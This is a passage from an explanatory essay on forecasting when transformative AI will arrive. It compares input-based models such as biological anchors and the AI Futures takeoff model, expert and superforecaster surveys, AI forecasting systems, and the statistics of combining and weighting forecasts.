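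Later research showed that the pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so the image-recognition figure would have been much too low for the most advanced AI even without Cotra's adjustment.

Alexander writes that forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 looks like a slip, because he gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Crox gives about 2.5 for Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, whose settings imply a factor of about 1.9 for physical compute and 1.3 for algorithms. The table below applies the formula to these rates, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and setting the target twelve orders of magnitude higher, roughly the distance Alexander describes.

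| Inputs corrected | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.9 | × 1.3 | 31 | 2051 |
| Physical compute only | × 3.6 | × 1.3 | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | × 1.9 | × 3.0 | 16 | 2036 |
| Both | × 3.6 | × 3.0 | 12 | 2032 |

This is a simplification, because neither Cotra nor Davidson assumed constant growth. The result narrowly supports Alexander's claim that the algorithms figure did the most harm. Correcting that figure brings the date forward by 15 years, compared with 13 years for correcting physical compute alone. With Davidson's settings, at least, the forecast of physical compute was also badly off.

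People also disagree about whether the structure held up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the report, expected a new kind of technique that no estimate of "algorithmic progress" would capture. Alexander replies that none has appeared, and he considers the speed-up from reasoning models too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* counts reasoning models as the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Part of GPT-5's improvement came from computation it does while answering, which training compute doesn't include. Cotra's framework can treat this as an unusually large gain in efficiency, but nobody could have forecast that gain from the earlier efficiency trend.

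### One model, three sets of inputs

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* shows how much the inputs matter when the structure stays the same. It replaces Cotra's anchors with scaling laws, empirical formulas for how a model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. Epoch AI uses these laws to bound the compute that transformative AI needs. Users can change that requirement and the forecasts of investment, hardware prices and algorithms.

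The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with top records of accuracy in earlier tournaments) about some of these inputs in a four-month tournament in 2022. Working with the institute, Hadshar put their answers into Epoch AI's model. The table converts the rates of algorithmic progress into yearly growth factors.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Experts | Superforecasters |
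|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, per year | × 1.6 to 4.5 | × 1.4 to 1.7 | × 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Growth in spending, per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

The medians are averages of five runs, since the model's output varies slightly from run to run. Growth in spending accounts for more of the 29-year spread than any other input, with algorithmic progress close behind. Spending doubles in eight years at 9% annual growth and in about a year and a half at 60%. Crox's figure for actual growth, 2.5-fold or 150% a year, is above the top of Epoch AI's range.

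The three columns don't compare the forecasters fairly. Epoch AI had access to research published after the tournament closed. It also gave 80% intervals, while the tournament ranges run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. The tournament's question about algorithms and Cotra's source both concerned image recognition. About a third of the experts worked in fields other than AI or general existential risk.

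Changing the inputs also doesn't show what people think of the model itself. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. For experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%. Part of the gap arises because the survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the model only estimates when someone could train such a system. The rest suggests that most participants wouldn't have accepted the model's structure.

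### Feedback from AI research

Cotra's calculation left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before transformative AI arrived. Davidson's model includes this as a feedback loop.

1. The effective compute of the best system determines what share of tasks AI can automate, weighted by their economic value. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% to 20% takes two orders of magnitude, and going from 20% to 100% takes four more.
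2. Automated work adds to the human labour that goes into research on chips and algorithms.
3. More research yields better chips and algorithms. Each doubling of research input on algorithms gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so inputs that grow 2.4-fold a year make algorithms 2.4^1.25, or about three, times as efficient.
4. Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

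In Davidson's model, investment also surges once AI can do about a fifth of tasks, because companies then recognise how much it could earn. With his original settings, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The model put full automation at around 2040 (Alexander gives 2043).

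Crox reran the model with two changes. Using Epoch AI's faster growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the required compute alone, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in the inputs and for other scenarios, Crox settled on a mean of 2030. Epoch AI's numbers account for only about half of the change, though Alexander attributes the 2030 date to them.

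The other half comes from a judgement about how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate. Crox assumed 2.5% of tasks, then used Davidson's distances to work out how much more compute full automation would need. He admits this figure is hard to ground in data. Full automation would come by the end of 2026 if the share was 10%, the distances were shorter and growth didn't slow. It would come in the mid-2030s if the share was 1%, the distances were longer and growth slowed seriously.

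In Crox's central scenario, the loop barely changes the pace of progress until AI can automate more than 80% of research. Algorithmic efficiency then rises by six or seven orders of magnitude within two years.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, replaces the anchors with METR's time horizon. It relates the horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, so slower growth in compute or research staff also slows the growth of the horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and the model estimates the effective compute needed to reach it. Naam's doubts about whether benchmark horizons reflect real work also apply here. A second stage runs until AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, AI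 improves itself without human researchers.

The forecast date of full coding automation depends heavily on two assumptions, the shape of the horizon's growth and its doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, expects each doubling to need less progress than the one before. If he assumed plain exponential growth instead and kept his other settings, his date would be five years later, in 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months would bring the date forward to 2030.

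The other is how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. With median settings, the new model's date for superhuman coding was about five years later than that of the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, and about two of those years were due to a smaller projected speed-up from automation. The earlier model had ignored diminishing returns to research and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the limited supply of compute for experiments, and revised estimates of other parameters each added about a year. The modellers say these improvements changed their view more than new evidence about AI did. New evidence has since brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

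In the third stage, the main parameter is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. It largely determines whether successive doublings of research speed take less time or more. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and call the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one q. Ten doublings then take

6 × (1 − q^10) / (1 − q) months

The *AI 2027* model used a q of about 0.7, which gives 19 months. The new model's median is 1.2, which gives 13 years. These times count only improvements in taste. In the full model, growing compute shortens the wait. The modellers are very uncertain about the median, as q is below 1 in 38% of their simulations.

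### Do free parameters hide judgement?

A model with this many adjustable numbers can produce almost any date. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. The commenter argues that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted other parameters until the date sounded reasonable again. Nobody can test this for Cotra, but Crox's update shows how it could happen. His 2.5% was a guess, and it led to a date near the one many people in the field already expected.

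*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* raises a different objection, to relying on errors to average out. Multiplying rough guesses often works because the errors partly cancel. If five independent factors are each typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by 2^√5, or about 4.7, instead of 32. But this fails if even one factor has no connection to reality. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how to build AI. Alexander points out that dropping that anchor barely changes the date. But according to the post, the same reasoning produced the other anchors, so they deserve less trust too.

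Defenders of input-based models answer that every forecast contains guesses, and a model at least makes them visible. The AI Futures modellers say that many of their parameter values are "intuitive guesses", and readers can change those values on a website. Cotra said in her report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and the blogger Nostalgebraist singled out that weakness in an early critique. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. If Cotra had published only the year 2050, nobody could have found the faulty assumption or calculated how correcting it would change the forecast.

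The defenders have the better argument, but the forecast was overconfident even though its inputs were published. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn had warned that it was too certain because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. In the simplified table above, varying algorithmic progress alone from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year gives dates from 2036 to 2051.

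Some uncertainty also lies outside the parameters. The model's median for full coding automation was late 2030, but Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures modellers, set his own at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with outcomes. Modellers could help by publishing a range for every input before they calculate a date, so that they can't quietly adjust one guess to make up for another.

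## The case for pooling human judgement

Every forecasting method requires judgement at some step. Eli Lifland had no formula for how much to add when he moved his forecast later than his own model's, and anyone who extends METR's trend has to choose which years to fit. If judgement is unavoidable, it's better to ask many people, record their answers as probabilities and score them later than to leave the choice to one analyst.

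People also know things that aren't in any data series. An engineer at an AI company may have seen an unreleased model work months before anyone can add it to a public chart. Sarma and colleagues count this direct knowledge of technical progress as a strength of expert surveys.

Some questions have no data series to extrapolate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether progress in the next few years could compress the six years of advances from 2018 to 2024 into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Forecasters can use a trend line to estimate when AI might manage such projects, but not how much faster research would then go.

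Pooling helps because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose three people give an event a 40%, 60% and 80% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.187, but their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Under this rule, the mean forecast can never do worse than its members' average, and the gain equals the variance of their forecasts. The pool often also beats most of its members, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, point out that this usually assumes independent and unbiased judgements. If everyone underestimates AI for the same reason, averaging does not remove the error.

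### What the IARPA tournaments found

The best evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from tournaments run in the early 2010s by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. One academic team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited people to assign probabilities to the possible answers to geopolitical questions, then scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known.

Forecasters in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year became known as superforecasters. They kept their lead over several years, whereas most would have dropped back towards the average the next year if luck had put them there. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of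 the best human forecasters*.

The project also ran randomised trials of ways to improve accuracy. A short course in probabilistic reasoning helped, and so did putting people in teams where they could compare arguments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls these trials the strongest evidence it knows of that teams consistently beat individuals. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' work.)

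Most of the questions resolved within a year, so the tournaments established that skill at forecasting short-range geopolitics exists, lasts and can improve. They are much weaker evidence about anyone's ability to predict the date of an AI milestone 20 years away.

### Who the AI panels ask, and how

Three panels supply most of the judgemental forecasts about AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey's results for 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it also asked about some inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues describe.

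| | AI Impacts survey | Persuasion tournament | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2016, 2022, 2023 | June to October 2022 | Monthly since June 2025 |
| Who | In 2023, 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public |
| How | A single questionnaire | Four stages, with team discussion | Repeated surveys with written reasons |
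| Payment | Same whatever the accuracy | For accuracy, and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts | Depends on accuracy, through a proper scoring rule |

Paying forecasters for accuracy gives them a reason to think hard and report what they believe. Earlier research found that forecasts made under proper scoring rules were more accurate than those made without such incentives. The median time spent on each LEAP survey is 44 minutes for experts and 90 minutes for superforecasters. But the incentive works directly only on questions that resolve soon, and many of the important ones concern 2040 or later.

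The persuasion tournament offered strong incentives but drew few forecasts about AI. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Hadshar reports that the median probability of this happening by 2050 was 20.5% among about 30 superforecasters and 45.5% among 12 to 15 experts, only five of whom specialised in AI. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

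LEAP has a broader panel. Its organisers approached highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers, because governments tend to consult them. Of the 4,013 people on the recruitment lists for those four groups, 280 completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the characteristics of the people they had set out to reach, and their main results didn't change. Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, though. If people who expect fast progress are too busy building AI to fill in surveys, the panel's dates will be too late.

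For most quantities, LEAP's experts give a median and a range, so the researchers can separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Each accounts for about half of the total spread. The experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. But a quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

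### How much the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked about nearly the same prospect in two ways. They asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which each event had a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

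| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every occupation too, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It is much later, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. When they asked about tasks, but not occupations, they told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before asking about all occupations, they asked people when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then asked them to name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led people to give later dates for all occupations.

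The format of the answer also affects the forecast. A random half of the researchers said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

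That 17-year difference exceeds the 13-year shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The shift still looks real, because it was significant among people who had answered in the same format. Even the 34-year answer was sooner than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years. So, as with METR's horizons, the change over time is more trustworthy than the level. Repeating a survey with the same wording can show that researchers now expect AI sooner, but rephrasing the question could move the forecast date by decades.

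Superforecasters' answers also depend on how AGI is defined. The ones who gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 took part in a follow-up survey that defined AGI mainly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. The median there was 13% by 2070. Other differences may explain part of the drop, since more people answered the follow-up and nobody paid them for accuracy, but the drop is large given that the date was 20 years later.

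LEAP's questions are more precise, but one of them still caused confusion. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of the panel would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. They reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of that scenario. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 20%, because they expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute reworded the result as the expected share of panellists who would choose "rapid".

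Background information can be wrong too. LEAP's organisers told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but the source later revised that figure to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure panellists saw but only about four times the revised midpoint. Nobody knows what they would have forecast from the revised estimate.

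### AI systems as forecasters

Human panels are slow and expensive. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. AI forecasting systems usually have language models search for evidence, then combine several models' probabilities into one.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions come partly from data series such as share prices and partly from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Its post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best model 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters, about a year's progress, and extrapolated the trend to parity in November 2026. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*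 reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are equally good, and the human forecasts in this comparison are old. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. The trials described above suggest that teams would have done better. The newest models also answered none of the questions that the original superforecasters did, so the institute has to adjust scores for difficulty.

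A further weakness of market questions is that forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by 11 August no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price it was given. A system could therefore get close to the top by copying that price.

Live contests avoid relying on an old human baseline. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of AI systems faced ten of the site's best human forecasters on 99 questions in spring 2026. The AI team's average score was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the humans did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20.03. When scored individually, though, nine of the ten humans still beat every AI system.

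In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The contest is seasonal and open to people and machines. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests. The Metaculus match is better evidence, and it suggests that AI teams are now close to the best human teams on questions that resolve within months.

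Developers can also backtest an AI forecaster, which is impossible with a person who remembers what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, casts doubt on claims of superhuman accuracy based on such tests. Later news can leak in through search results, and a model can't reliably disregard what it learned in training.

### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

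Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened, then adjust a little for the specific case. Metaculus similarly tells its own AI forecasters, in its standard prompt, that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

In AI, the status quo is fast growth. With a doubling time of 120 days, time horizons grow about eightfold in a year. A forecaster who cautiously expects half as many doublings would predict less than threefold growth. Forecasters can still use base rates here, but they have to take them from the growth rate rather than the current level. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, usually a losing strategy, may have done better in AI than the strategy that usually wins.

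According to Scott Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some researchers he consulted see no special problem, because AI capabilities rise together. A forecaster who was too low on one question was probably too low on the rest, so several years of misses may amount to one large error. That's a fair statistical point, but shared error also removes much of the benefit of pooling, because the median of a hundred forecasts will be too low if the forecasters all make the same mistake.

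AI forecasters aren't an obvious alternative to human ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a model told to assume fast progress raises its answers to all AI questions without working out what fast progress would imply. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. No one has had time to test AI forecasters properly on questions that take years to resolve.

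AI researchers know the technology better, but Grace and colleagues caution that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall across 38 questions on AI and other risks that had resolved by mid-2025. Neither a geopolitical track record nor a research career is therefore enough to decide whose AI forecasts deserve more weight. A track record on AI questions would be better evidence, and LEAP is collecting one. It asks the same panellists about outcomes from the end of 2025 to 2040, so researchers will be able to check whether those who do best on near-term AI questions differ from the rest in their long-run forecasts.

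## The case for combining methods, and how weights are set

A forecaster with a trend line, an input-based model and a survey can't know which will be most accurate until panels such as LEAP have built up a track record. Combining them removes the need to pick one. The combination also tends to be more accurate than the typical method in it, because one method's error can offset another's. How much accuracy improves depends on whether the methods err in different directions and on how the forecaster weights them.

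### When an average beats its parts

Suppose two methods each forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone. Neither is systematically early or late, and their typical errors, measured as standard deviations, are σ₁ and σ₂. The correlation between the errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the first method gets weight w₁ and the second gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

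w₁²σ₁² + (1 − w₁)²σ₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)ρσ₁σ₂

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), worked out which weight makes this variance smallest. Setting its derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If two methods have typical errors of 1 year and 1.5 years, and those errors are unrelated, the formula gives the first method a weight of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. If the correlation ρ between the errors is 0.8, the weight is 1.05/0.85, or 1.24.

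| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the better method | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| Typical error with the best weights | 0.83 years | 0.98 years |
| Typical error with equal weights | 0.90 years | 1.19 years |
| Typical error of the better method alone | 1 year | 1 year |

Because the weights sum to 1, giving the better method a weight of 1.24 leaves the worse one with −0.24. If the better method forecasts 2030 and the worse one 2032, the combined forecast is mid-2029, earlier than both. This can make sense because when both methods are too late, the worse one tends to be later still, so its later date suggests that 2030 is also too late.

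With these two error sizes, equal weights beat the better method only if the correlation ρ is below 0.25. But that comparison assumes the forecaster knows which method is better. Picking one of the two at random gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.27 years, and equal weights improve on that even when ρ is 0.8.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, an analyst has to estimate σ₁, σ₂ and ρ from past errors, and the formula is very sensitive to the correlation ρ when it is high. The errors from ten past forecasts by each method might have a correlation of 0.8, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. Over that range, the best weight on the better method goes from 0.8 to 2.1, even if the analyst knows σ₁ and σ₂ exactly.

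It helps to assume that the errors are uncorrelated and estimate only their sizes. If the worse method's typical error is 1.5 times the better one's, estimated weights become as accurate as equal weights after about five past forecasts from each method. If it is only 1.2 times as large, they need about 30. Both figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. Estimated weights can be far off when there is little data, whereas the error in equal weights is fixed, and it is small when the methods are about equally good.

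Simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly beaten weighted averages that should be better in theory, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), attribute it to error in estimating the weights. Their simulations also support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors when estimating weights.

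The largest test of combinations is the M4 competition, which Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos ran in 2018. It compared 61 methods on 100,000 data series, mostly from business and economics. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. A plain average of three simple extrapolation methods, which the organisers included as a benchmark, was more accurate than any of the three. None of the entries that relied on machine learning alone beat that average.

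The winner was a hybrid of a statistical method and a neural network, and its errors were close to 10% smaller than those of the plain average. The second-place entry combined methods using weights that an algorithm had learned from features of the series. Learned weights can therefore beat equal ones, but this algorithm had a huge collection of series to learn from. Someone forecasting AI capabilities may have fewer than five resolved forecasts of comparable milestones from each method.

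Weighting people by their track records is easier, because they answer many questions. Metaculus has published both a community forecast and a second forecast that gives more weight to users with better records. In an early version of the site's track record, the second forecast scored better in every comparison.

| Log score | Community forecast | Performance-weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions, at resolution | 0.426 | 0.438 |
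| Yes-no questions, over their whole life | 0.261 | 0.280 |
| Numerical questions, at resolution | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| Numerical questions, over their whole life | 1.55 | 1.57 |

Performance weighting probably helped a little, with gains of about 1% to 7% and no error ranges given. Even when individuals differ greatly in accuracy, weighted and unweighted pools of hundreds of people can be almost equally accurate, because the unweighted pool already cancels much of the individual error.

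### Why AI forecasts tend to miss together

Forecasts that look different often rest on the same measurements. METR's time horizons are the data for trend extrapolation, and the AI Futures Project used them to set the capability its input-based model has to reach. Ho and colleagues used them to translate their own capability score into working time. Forecasting panelists can see the same charts. If METR's tasks make every AI system look more capable than it is, all these forecasts will predict dates that are too early.

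Even methods that use separate data can share errors, as the time-based and production-based forecasts of technology costs usually did. An unexpected change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, causes errors in every method that doesn't account for it.

For n equally accurate methods with the same correlation between each pair, the variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging more methods reduces the errors specific to each method, but not the errors they share. If the methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a hundred of them is only as accurate as averaging about 1.25 independent ones. Adding a less accurate method can therefore improve the average if its errors are less correlated with the others. For example, averaging two methods that each have a typical error of one year and a correlation of 0.8 gives a typical error of 0.95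 years. Replacing one of them with a method whose typical error is 1.5 years, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other's, lowers this to 0.90 years.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it, though they caution that all the methods have serious limitations. They call these methods independent, but the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement should count for less. Sarma and colleagues also propose bringing in econometricians, historians of technology and other outsiders, which is more useful here because people who start from different evidence are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

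### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Two forecasters give an event a 1% and a 30% chance. The simple average is 15.5%. The other common rule averages on the logit scale, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1/99 and 30/70, or 0.0101 and 0.4286. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.0658, and converting back gives

0.0658 / 1.0658 = 6.2%

The two rules suit different kinds of disagreement. If each probability comes from a different theory, and one of the theories is right, the average is correct by the laws of probability. A forecaster who finds the two theories equally plausible should say 15.5%.

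If both numbers are careful judgements by people who have already allowed for rival theories, the case for the geometric mean is stronger. It treats a move from 1% to 2% as a large change of opinion, which is right because the odds double. It also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both forecasters learn something that triples their odds. The geometric mean gives the same answer whether their forecasts are pooled before or after the update, but the simple average gives 35% if they are pooled before and 30% if they are pooled after.

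The weakness of the geometric mean is that one very confident forecaster can dominate it. If the first forecaster says 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 6.2% to 0.7%, while the simple average falls only from 15.5% to 15.0%. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasters believe.

Both rules can also give probabilities too close to 50%. If three people start from even odds and each reach 70% after finding a different piece of evidence, both rules give 70%. But a person with all three pieces would multiply the odds, (7/3)³ = 12.7, and reach 93%. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to some power a. With a = 2, the pooled 70% becomes 84%.

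The right power a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If all three had read the same chart, the combined forecast should stay at 70%, so a should be 1. AI forecasters share much of their evidence, which is a reason to extremize little or not at all. The method also assumes that 50% is the natural starting point, which is doubtful for rare events. For example, extremizing the 6.2% above with a = 2 gives 0.4%, which is lower than either forecaster's estimate.

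### Merging two views of the date

The choice of rule matters even more for dates. Suppose one normally distributed forecast has a median of 2028 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and another has a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of 8 years. A forecaster who weights them equally can average the probabilities for each year, take the geometric mean of the odds of arrival by each year, or average the dates at each percentile.

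| Chance of arrival by | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Average of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| 2036 | 52% | 97% | 27% |
| 2045 | 63% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| Median date | 2032 | 2032 | 2039 |

The average of probabilities keeps both views and has two peaks, one around each original median. Its median, 2032, falls between them. The chance of arrival between 2032 and 2036 is only 2 or 3%, so the median would badly mislead anyone who took it for the most likely date. The median is also sensitive to the weights. It falls in 2030 if the early view gets 55% of the weight, and in 2039 if it gets 45%.

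The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to the more confident forecast. By 2036 the early forecast leaves almost no chance that the milestone is still to come, which keeps the combined probability high even though the later forecast is much less certain. Averaging the dates has a different flaw, because it puts the peak in 2039, a year that the early forecast practically rules out and that is too early under the later one.

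If the disagreement is about which theory of AI progress is right, averaging the probabilities is the sensible choice. The combined forecast should be shown with a chart or several percentiles, because the median alone hides the disagreement.

### Epoch AI's weighting exercise

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) compared five models and five judgemental forecasts. Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted the models by how likely each one's assumptions were to be essentially accurate. They weighted the judgemental forecasts by how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on the subject.

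The models included Cotra's biological anchors and four others.

- Semi-informative priors, by Tom Davidson, treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts and asks how likely the next attempt is to succeed.
- Phase transitions looks at how often the world economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth.
- The insights-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made.
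- Whole brain emulation estimates when a detailed simulation of a human brain will be feasible.

| Model | Lowest and highest weight | Average weight | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.14 to 0.83 | 0.50 | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.08 to 0.50 | 0.28 | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0.16 | 8% | 21% |
| Insights-based | 0 to 0.15 | 0.03 | 8% | 15% |
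| Whole brain emulation | 0 to 0.07 | 0.03 | 25% | 88% |

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities because each model starts from different assumptions, and its weight represents the chance that those assumptions are right. The combined median was 2089. Epoch AI combined the judgemental forecasts using the geometric mean of odds because they were all-things-considered views, and the median was 2045. Among these forecasts, it gave the largest weight, 0.40, to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests. It gave 0.23 to Metaculus and 0.08 to the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

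Epoch AI warned that the combined model forecast was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling rule. At the dates in the table, though, the weights matter more. With the average weights, averaging the probabilities gives a 29% chance by 2050, and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. Epoch AI's fitted curves gave 27%. With the weights of the colleague who most favoured biological anchors, averaging the probabilities gives 41% by 2050 and 68% by 2100. With the weights of the colleague who least favoured them, it gives 16% and 33%. The same five models would therefore put the first colleague's median in this century and the second's after it.

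The weights show only how much the staff trusted each forecast, since no outcome can yet show whose weights were better. The staff were also more familiar with Samotsvety and Metaculus than with some of the alternatives, which may have raised those weights. Some of the forecasts also overlap. Cotra's personal forecast grew out of the biological anchors model, and staff who gave more weight to one tended to give more to the other. Epoch AI kept models and judgements in separate pools, but anyone who merged the pools would count much of her reasoning twice.

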